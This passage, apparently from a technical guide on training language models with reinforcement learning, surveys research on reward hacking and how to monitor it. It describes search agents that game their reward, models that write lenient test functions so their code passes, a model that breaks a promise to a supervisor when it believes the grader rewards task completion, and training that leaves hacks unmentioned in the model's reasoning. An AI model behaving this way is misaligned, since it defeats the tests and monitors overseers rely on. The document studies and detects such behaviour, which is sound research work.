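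A smaller example has two roles, reasoning and extraction. Accuracy is 20 per cent when the untrained model fills both roles, 26 per cent when only reasoning is trained, 28 per cent when only extraction is trained, and 40 per cent when both are. Training reasoning adds 6 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 9 points. Training extraction adds 8 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its value is 11. The two values add up to the whole gain of 20 points.

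In Selvendran's tests, better query writing never accounted for more than 15 per cent of the gain. Extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain in larger models and in those that already gave well-formatted answers. So a search agent can become far more accurate without becoming much better at writing queries.

Some gains require very little learning. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent using GRPO with some changes from later variants, including DAPO. The agent often failed questions that required two or three searches because it ran out of turns. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 points. In another run, describing the search tool more accurately greatly improved validation results, while the training score barely changed.

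### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

Verma first rewarded the agent only for the F1 score of its answer. It improved by guessing better from memory, not by searching better. Accuracy does not distinguish the two, but an agent that relies on memory will probably fail on facts it has not memorised. Verma therefore added four terms for behaviour:

reward = F1 + w₁ · grounding − w₂ · cost − w₃ · redundancy − w₄ · invalid actions.

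Grounding measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer. The other terms penalise many tool calls, near-identical queries and malformed calls. The constants w₁ to w₄ set how much each term counts.

Each behavioural term counts whether or not the answer is correct, so GRPO can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and their behavioural terms add up to 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. With F1 alone, all four would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. With the summed reward, the second and fourth answers have positive advantages, so the model learns to give wrong answers that score well on the behavioural terms.

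The table shows what happened in Verma's run.

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Responses too long and cut off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Bad | Length limit doubled before this attempt |

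Verma's text puts the split between reward and accuracy at step 1,302, but the table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. The training curve was misleading at that earlier point because the score still looked good. By step 1,302 the score had collapsed too, so the problem was visible in the curve.

The text also describes an agent that searched a lot, but the table gives about one query per question at step 1,000. The lower figure makes sense given the reward, because an agent that searched once and built its answer from words in the results would score well on both grounding and cost even if the answer was wrong.

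The drop of 6.9 points may be less certain than it looks, because the table does not give the number of questions. Early in the project, Verma tested on only about 36 questions per dataset. If the two averages came from six datasets of that size, the drop would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be luck. With 500 questions per dataset, it would be more than 6 standard errors.

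After the first collapse, Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers and doubled it. Training collapsed again, and Verma concluded that the structure of the reward was the cause. The second collapse does make simple truncation unlikely. However, in a later test with the summed reward, training declined but did not collapse. The summed reward therefore explains the fall in accuracy better than it explains the complete collapse, which may also have depended on another weakness in the original set-up.

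### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's remedy was a *correctness gate*, which multiplies the behavioural terms by a number that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (behavioural terms), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The multiplier is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. The next table compares the summed and gated rewards for four invented answers.

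| Answer | F1 | Behavioural terms | Summed reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, well-behaved | 0 | +0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wrong, badly behaved | 0 | −0.2 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Half right, badly behaved | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Right, well-behaved | 1 | +0.4 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

The summed reward ranks the well-behaved wrong answer above the half-right one, and the gate reverses this order. Changing the weights could fix this pair, but Verma argues that the model would then learn to collect another mix of behavioural points without being right.

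A drawback of the gate, shown in the first two rows, is that the agent is not penalised for making twenty pointless searches before a wrong answer, because all wrong answers earn 0. On hard questions, where most answers are wrong, the behavioural terms have little influence.

If F1 is close to zero on almost every rollout, the gate stays shut and the rollouts within nearly every group get the same reward. Verma says the gate fixes reward hacking but not this *cold start*, and recommends first training the model on good examples, giving more partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

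Verma prefers a smooth gate to one that switches from 0 to 1, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That reason is weak, because the policy gradient never differentiates the reward. The better reason is that a smooth gate gives partly correct answers some credit for good behaviour.

Verma tested the design by removing or changing parts of it. These four tests produced results:

- With F1 as the only reward, the agent made too many tool calls and training collapsed. Verma stopped the run at about step 600.
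- With the summed reward and no gate, training survived, but the results were worse and declined.
- Without Clip-Cov, a change to the update that controls entropy, performance zigzagged, and questions that needed several searches suffered.
- With a constant gate in place of one that changes with correctness, the results were the worst of the four.

Verma attributes the survival of the runs with several reward terms to variety in the reward. When the model can learn no more from F1 on the questions within its reach, the answers in a group may still score differently on grounding or cost. This fits how GRPO works, though the extra terms help only if they measure something the designers want.

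Tests that removed one behavioural term at a time are less complete, so there is little evidence yet about which of these terms are necessary. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost term at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy term had not started.

The size of the gate's benefit is also uncertain. Verma's best agent, which used the gate and Clip-Cov, averaged 30.8 per cent in one test with 500 questions per dataset and 23.1 per cent in another. Verma had not found the cause of this 7.7-point difference, which is larger than the 6.9-point drop that prompted the new reward. The ranking is more reliable, because the agent was the best of its family in both tests.

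Small tests had also made progress look better than it was. The agent scored 66.7 per cent on about 36 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, but 55.6 per cent on 500. In a standard comparison, Verma's gated agent averaged 28.2 per cent, while Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter agent, averaged 33.9 per cent. Verma's agent did beat Search-R1 on two of six datasets.

### Planted biases in a rubric judge

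In Verma's run, a separate accuracy score exposed the problem. Rubric-based training usually has no such score, so it is hard to tell whether a rising grade reflects better answers or a judge's bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting known biases. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on

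reward = score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 · (1 if the response has the planted feature, otherwise 0).

The judge's ordinary score served as the reference for quality. That score is imperfect because it comes from a language model, but the policy could gain the bonus without raising it.

A bonus of 0.5 can determine which response in a group gets a positive advantage. If four responses all have an ordinary score of 0.6 and only one earns the bonus by including self-praise, the rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.1. The response with self-praise gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each.

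The researchers planted four biases, one per run: a preference for specific words, a particular format, blessing phrases, and self-praise. They tried each one on an instruction-following dataset and on health questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The policy did not exploit the blessing bias in instruction following or the format bias in health questions, perhaps because it rarely produced those features and so rarely received the bonus.

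The onset varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues dated it to the first step at which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature passed set thresholds. In instruction following, it came at step 116 for specific words, 301 for format and 478 for self-praise. The earliest onset in any run was at step 68. Only two of the six affected runs had reached the onset by step 100, so a check at that point would have missed the other four.

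Once hacking began, the rate of the planted behaviour rose by at least 40 per cent over the next 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the format feature. When Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the required format 66 per cent of the time and each of the other three features at least 95 per cent of the time. The model's limited ability to produce the format probably slowed the hacking, so a stronger model might exploit the same bias sooner.

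They then tested the trained models on separate benchmarks. Arena-Hard is a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of responses.

| Planted bias | Instruction following | Arena-Hard, same models | Health questions | Arena-Hard, same models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Specific words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
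| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | no hacking | no hacking |
| Blessing phrases | no hacking | no hacking | 43.2 | 10.7 |

All six affected models did worse on their own type of task than the model trained without a planted bias. The instruction-following models also did worse than the untrained model. Two of the three health models did slightly better than the untrained model, but still lost most of the benefit of training.

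These losses barely showed in Arena-Hard scores. Four of the six affected models scored about as well as the model trained without a planted bias, or better. The self-praising instruction model had the lowest instruction-following score, yet it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the unbiased model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favours some of the same features. Scores on a writing benchmark fell for all six models, so general tests can help reveal the problem, but a developer who used only Arena-Hard could have chosen the wrong model.

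### Comparing responses and containing hacks

One response to judge bias is to have the judge compare two outputs instead of scoring one. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then rewarded it for identifying a behaviour they had planted, and it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

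A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model was more robust. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to find to keep false alarms low. The best set-up scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

Another option is to have a monitor detect hacks and subtract a penalty from the reward, but the model may then learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from the detected hacks but confined that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This prevented reward hacks, including some the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors. The summaries of both projects describe the training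 only as reinforcement learning, without specifying PPO or GRPO.

Preventing reward hacking matters beyond the tasks where it occurs, because models that learn it could also misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging research. The evidence Hu and colleagues cite for this includes a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production training environments.

### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

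Such spreading may happen because the model learns to aim at the grader's approval in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*, and defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of the circling boat, which hacks its reward but has no concept of reward. Conversely, a coding model seeks reward without hacking it if it decides against faking its test results only because a grader would probably notice. Its reward curve could be identical to that of a model that never considered cheating.

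To tell such models apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred coding style A and users who preferred style B, and the second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses style A 80 per cent of the time and the second copy uses it 30 per cent of the time, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points.

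The grader's preferences must conflict with the users'. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that other parties shared it, so a model could follow the grader's style in an honest attempt to please users.

The researchers applied this test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. OpenAI's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

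In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 per cent was close to the late model's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion hardly changed its behaviour. Believing that it rewarded honesty had a much larger effect. The late model could act honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

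To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack rewards. The gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also trained models to please one party, and on short Python tasks the test identified that party each time.

The results apply only to the coding and honesty tests used, and the documents could favour one party in a way the researchers did not notice. In the first attempt to repeat the finding on another model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. vigji's summary does not specify the algorithm either. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this does not refute the original result, but it suggests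 that training on checked answers does not always make a model more reward-seeking.

### Tracing a trait to its cause

A test of this kind can show that a trait has become more common, but not which part of training caused it. On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a method for finding the cause, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They want developers to be able to find and remove the pressure behind an unwanted trait.

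For example, the right fix for an increase in self-praise depends on its cause. The judge may give points for self-praise, or it may happen to appear in responses that are good for other reasons. If the judge is rewarding it, correcting the judge should reverse the trend. If it only accompanies good responses, the judge may have no bias to correct, and the developer would need good responses without self-praise in the same groups so that the model could learn that the praise adds nothing.

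## Measuring behaviour apart from the reward

Developers have to notice an unwanted trait before they can trace its cause. The reward curve may not reveal it, so they also need measurements of the policy's behaviour that are independent of the reward.

### What makes a measurement independent

A measurement stops being independent once training optimises it. Grounding in the retrieved text would have been a useful check on the answers of Verma's search agent if the reward had not included it.

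A measurement can also share the reward's mistakes without being part of the reward. A second reward model trained on the same human comparisons will probably also score overlong answers too highly. Verma built an audit log that records each rollout's searches, retrieved documents and type of error, and argues that this log would have exposed the reward hacking. Some of its entries would have, but the log reuses the reward's grounding signal, so a wrong answer assembled from words in the search results could still count as grounded. The reward and the log also both extract the searches from the raw transcript, so a mistake in that step would affect both.

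Even a good test loses some of its independence if developers keep using it to choose checkpoints (saved copies of the policy). Suppose 20 checkpoints would each get 50 per cent of all possible questions right, and each is tested on its own set of 36 questions. The standard error of each score is 8.3 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 66 per cent on average, through luck alone. With 500 questions each, it will score about 54 per cent. If all the checkpoints answer the same questions, their chance errors are partly shared, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

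Verma chose an early checkpoint in this way. It scored 41.7 per cent on about 36 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, but 35.0 per cent on 500. The usual remedy is to keep a second set of questions that nobody looks at until the choice is final.

### Signals logged during training

Training software can log several signals at every update with almost no extra computation. These signals mostly describe the optimisation, so they are more useful as warnings of a breakdown than as measures of how well the policy does its task. Verma found that they often changed 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly broke down, and recommends setting alarm levels before a run starts. One suggested alarm is entropy below 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps. These figures come from one developer's runs, mostly with GRPO and its variants, so other set-ups will need their own.

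Falling *entropy* can show that the policy has stopped exploring. In the first version of Verma's search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The rollouts in each group became so similar that their rewards hardly differed, and learning stalled without any error message. But entropy also falls when a policy becomes confident for good reasons, and it can stay high while the policy fails, as it did when Moalla and colleagues' Atari policy collapsed to the same action probabilities on every screen.

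*KL divergence* from the reference policy measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has improved. It can also stay low when behaviour changes substantially. Suppose a model starts with a 1 per cent chance of praising its own answer and ends up always doing so. That change alone needs only ln 100 = 4.6 nats per response, or about 0.009 nats per token over 500 tokens, which would hardly show on a plot.

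The *clip fraction* is the share of samples whose probability ratios fall outside the clipping range. A value near 1 means that the policy is changing too fast for the batch to provide reliable updates. Verma describes this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A single update can change about 10 per cent of the expert choices, which makes the token probabilities before and after it hard to compare. However, the clip fraction counts a ratio of 1.21 the same as a ratio of 4, so it can be low while a few samples are far out of range. It also doesn't reliably detect reward hacking, since a policy can learn to exploit the reward in small steps.

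*Explained variance* measures how well the critic's predictions follow the differences between returns:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (return − prediction) / variance of returns.

Explained variance is one minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of the returns. If the returns have a variance of 100 and the errors have a variance of 20, the explained variance is 0.8. A value near zero means the critic is no better than a constant guess. But a critic that always predicts 1,000 points too high gets a perfect score of 1, because its errors do not vary. PPO software also usually uses the critic's own training targets as the returns. Ilyas and colleagues tested critics that matched their targets closely but were still far from the true returns.

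*Length* is easy to interpret for a robot that falls over, because its episodes get shorter. For a language model, it helps to divide the total number of tokens by the number of correct answers. If responses grow from 500 to 900 tokens while accuracy rises from 50 to 52 per cent, the number of tokens per correct answer rises from 1,000 to about 1,730, which suggests padding. Length does not help detect a humanoid that stands still for the whole episode, or a program that is short because it returns memorised test answers.

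Logging each *reward component* separately shows which part of the reward is rising. Verma describes runs in which the points for correct formatting reached their maximum while accuracy stayed at zero. The total reward would have risen even though the answers had not improved. PyTorch's checklist suggests that if a policy favours one easy component, it may help to multiply the components instead of adding them. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but a lower product (0.09 rather than 0.25). However, separate curves cannot show that a policy is exploiting an individual component, as the search agent did with grounding.

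A developer can also react to these signals too quickly. Verma found that the training score typically trailed the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps, so a curve that has been flat for ten steps is weak evidence that learning has stopped. In one run with a 32-billion-parameter model, the loss was zero on 70 per cent of the steps because all the responses within each group received the same reward, but the model still learned steadily from the other steps.

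### How large a held-out test must be

The most direct check is to score the policy on tasks kept out of training, using a measure that is not in the reward. This requires only computing time, so a developer can do it every few dozen updates. Small tests are quick but may be too noisy to detect a serious decline.

The fall from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent in Verma's run shows how much the number of questions matters. If both checkpoints answered n questions, the standard error of the difference is

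√( 0.268 × 0.732 / n + 0.199 × 0.801 / n ).

The table shows how the same fall of 6.9 points would look in tests of different sizes.

| Questions per checkpoint | Standard error of the difference | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 9.9 points | 0.7 standard errors |
| 216 (six datasets of 36) | 4.1 points | 1.7 standard errors |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 2.6 standard errors |
| 3,000 (six datasets of 500) | 1.1 points | 6.3 standard errors |

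Two equally good checkpoints would show a fall at least this large about one time in four with 36 questions, and about one time in 200 with 500 questions. A developer would need about 590 questions per checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

Giving both checkpoints the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, because the difference in accuracy depends only on the questions whose results changed. Suppose that out of 500 questions, 60 go from right to wrong and 25 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 7 percentage points, which is 35 / √85 = 3.8 standard errors from zero.

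Comparing training methods requires several seeds as well as a large test. In Verma's runs, final scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. By the same 80 per cent standard, showing that one method beats another by 5 points would take 16 runs of each method, and showing a 2-point lead would take nearly 100 of each.

The test settings can matter more than the sample size. One of Verma's trained models, with 14 billion parameters, was 16.7 points ahead of its baseline when it always chose the most probable next token. With thinking mode on, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it was 23.6 points behind. In another test, a limit of 512 tokens cut off the reasoning before the answer, which made a good model seem to perform badly. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the same model scored 90.5 per cent, compared with 89.5 for the untrained model.

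A held-out score can also fall because the test formats its prompts differently from training. A typical sign is that malformed answers are common in the test but absent in training. Verma therefore recommends running the trained and untrained models through the same test script, with the prompt format used in training.

### Judges, people and individual rollouts

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often ask a separate language model to judge the responses. This is cheap enough to do at every saved checkpoint. But these judges tend to favour longer answers, answers shown in a particular position and their own writing. If the judge shares the reward model's biases, it will also give high scores to responses that exploit them. The self-praising model that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained scored well with a general benchmark's judge although it had become much worse at following instructions.

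In a blind comparison, people choose between responses from two checkpoints, shown in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced which. Zheng and colleagues used this method to show that a higher reward did not reliably mean better responses. Blind comparisons are slow, so they are best kept for important points, such as before choosing a final model. At 3 minutes per pair, 500 comparisons take 25 hours, and the win rate still has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way. They also fail if people cannot recognise a good answer. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after PPO than before, and hiding the source of an answer does not prevent that.

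Reading or watching some rollouts is often the quickest way to find out what a policy is doing. PyTorch's checklist recommends watching the agent because this can reveal exploits and bugs that learning curves do not. Rarer problems take more rollouts to find. If 5 per cent of rollouts contain a particular trick, a random sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of missing it (0.95²⁰), and a random sample of 60 has a 5 per cent chance. Some of the highest-scoring rollouts are also worth reading, since a successful exploit is likely to be among them.

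Individual rollouts also help explain a disappointing score. Verma sorted the search agent's errors by type and found a different main problem in each dataset. On Natural Questions, the agent often found the right evidence but extracted the answer imprecisely. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the search engine often failed to find the facts. On MuSiQue, the agent did not complete the chain of searches the questions required. More training on the same reward might help with the first and third problems, but it could not add missing documents to the search index.

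Tests under changed conditions are the best way to separate two explanations that fit the training data equally well. Moving the coin in CoinRun distinguishes a policy that heads for the coin from one that runs to the right. Hidden tests with new inputs do the same for a programming model. It is practical to run such tests regularly in simulation, but their details matter, as the humanoid push test showed before its pushes were randomly timed. A lower score may also mean only that the new conditions are harder. Running a simple baseline under both conditions and training a policy on the changed conditions both help to check this.

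### Language models as detectors of reward hacking

A language model can look for reward hacking in a large training run, where there are too many rollouts for people to read. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tests how well language models do this, using a benchmark of 92,761 entries from 11 public collections. In the main test, six models without special training read 5,021 prompts with responses, including long records of tool use. Each model rated how likely each response was to be reward hacking, from 0 to 100.

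The main score was *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen clean response. Suppose two hacks get ratings of 90 and 60, and two clean responses get 70 and 10. The hack has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

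| Detector | AUROC, all data together | Average AUROC within each source | Clean responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 0.938 | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% |

The second column is safer for comparing detectors. When all the data is pooled, a detector can score higher by ranking obvious hacks from one source above obviously clean responses from another. That ability is of little use to a developer with a single training environment. Grok's figures also leave out one of the harder sources, because the model was withdrawn before Quan and colleagues finished testing.

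The detectors were weaker on multi-turn tool use, where a model takes many actions before it finishes. On the two sources of this kind, the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate than on the other sources, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The length of the records may be responsible, but the two sources also differ from the rest in their tasks, formats and types of hack, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The weakness is important because developers increasingly train models on long tasks like these.

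A high AUROC also does not mean that most alarms are correct. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of hacks and wrongly flags 3.5 per cent of clean responses. If 1 per cent of 10,000 rollouts are hacks, it will flag 90 hacks and about 350 clean rollouts, so only about one alarm in five is correct. If half the rollouts are hacks, 96 per cent of alarms are correct. The alarms are therefore most reliable once hacking is widespread. To catch hacking early, someone would have to check the flagged rollouts by hand or with a more expensive model.

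A detector's accuracy also depends on its input. Removing the thinking text raised the AUROC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered Qwen Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. Quan and colleagues also trained detectors on some sources and tested them on a source left out of training. The training helped for five of the six sources. A developer should therefore check a detector on labelled examples from the environment where it will be used before relying on it.

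### When training hides the evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention a shortcut openly in that text. If training penalises such reasoning, the model may take the shortcut without mentioning it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced Google's approach to the safety of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training had put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

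- Words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the solution features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

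In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in such language. It is weaker evidence that the pressure also caused the 26 per cent rise in the hacks themselves, which may have happened anyway as the model got better at earning reward.

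The reasoning was a useful independent measurement until training started to optimise it. The solutions still contained evidence of the hacks, so checking them could find what checking the reasoning missed. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

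### Predicting when hacking will take over

Frequent testing is resource-intensive, so it would help to know in advance when a run is likely to go wrong. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator that predicts the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks.

Deng and colleagues trained small language models with GRPO on programming problems that had a deliberate loophole. In one version, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will check the solution but does not show that function, so the model can write its own, easier version. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and another 3 if it passes either the real tests or the model's own. An honest solution and a successful hack therefore both earn 3.5 points and look the same on the reward curve. To label the rollouts, they ran each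 solution on the real tests and checked whether the model's own test function was suspiciously lenient.

SimHack does not simulate the language model itself. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack, or anything else. It then repeats two steps:

1. Draw a batch of outcomes at random from these probabilities.
2. Compare the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and adjust the probabilities for all the problems.

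The second step accounts for the effect of one problem on another, since a model that learns to cheat on one problem may start cheating on others. SimHack estimates the strength of these effects from a few real training runs. It can then simulate a new run with, for example, a different learning rate or order of problems.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset in a 4-billion-parameter model for eight training set-ups. They compared its predictions with the alternative of running each set-up five times.

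| Method | Typical error in median onset | Rank correlation between set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

An error of 11.3 per cent means, for example, predicting step 223 when the real median is step 200. The rank correlation measures how well a method orders the set-ups from earliest to latest onset, with 1 being perfect.

A simulation can beat real runs here because the onset varies a great deal between seeds, which makes the median of five runs a rough estimate. SimHack used 100 simulated runs per set-up, which removes much of that noise. Its lead was much smaller for predicting an early onset, at the 20th percentile, with losses of 0.079 for SimHack and 0.083 for the real runs. The table doesn't include a simpler prediction method for comparison, such as one based on how often the model cheats before training. Deng and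 colleagues found that this initial rate can mislead, because a model that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the onset.

They then used SimHack to choose four ways of ordering the problems. In real training, these delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6 per cent on average compared with four standard orderings. Putting easy problems first made hacking take over sooner than many other orderings did, perhaps because correct solutions become rare once only hard problems are left.

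Sampling more rollouts per problem also tended to make hacking start earlier. Training can reinforce a hack only after it has appeared, and a hack is more likely to appear in a larger sample. If a model cheats on a problem 1 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing at least one hack is 15 per cent with 16 rollouts and 47 per cent with 64.

SimHack depends on a reliable way to label hacks, so it cannot predict hacking that nobody can detect. The target run must also use problems from the same pool as the earlier runs, and the evaluation covered only two loopholes. SimHack places onset at the point where half of all rollouts are hacks, which is late because the policy may already have been getting worse for some time. It would be sensible to schedule the more demanding tests well before the predicted onset and run the less demanding ones throughout.

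### Choosing the next measurement

The same pattern of curves can have several causes, which may need opposite responses. The table lists common patterns, each with a measurement that would help tell the causes apart.

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Measurement that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, held-out score falls | Reward hacking; overfitting to the training tasks; a different prompt format in the test | Score new rollouts on the training tasks with the held-out measure, then repeat the test with the training prompt format. A low score on the training tasks too points to hacking. |
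| Reward is flat, held-out score rises | Learning on a minority of tasks; rescaled rewards; a curriculum that is getting harder | Plot the original reward on a fixed set of tasks |
| Reward and held-out score are both flat | Groups with identical rewards; a delay before progress shows; a task beyond the model's ability | Log the share of unanimous groups and the success rate over many tries per task |
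| Reward and response length both rise | More thorough answers; padding | Compare quality among responses of similar length |
| Reward rises, entropy falls | Justified confidence; loss of useful alternative methods | Measure pass@k on a fixed set and check the reasoning in the successful tries |
| Reward and KL divergence both rise | Real improvement; overoptimisation | Run a blind comparison with an earlier checkpoint |
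| Reward falls suddenly, entropy stays high | A collapsed network; harder tasks | Check whether action probabilities still differ between situations, and test an earlier checkpoint on the current tasks |
| Clip fraction approaches 1 | Learning rate too high; changes in which experts a model uses | Restart from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, and log the choice of experts |
| Training return is high, saved policy does badly | Missing input statistics; reliance on exploration noise | Reload the policy with its saved statistics and test it with and without noise |
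| Reasoning mentions fewer shortcuts, reward rises | Fewer shortcuts; shortcuts taken silently | Check the solutions themselves, for example with hidden tests |
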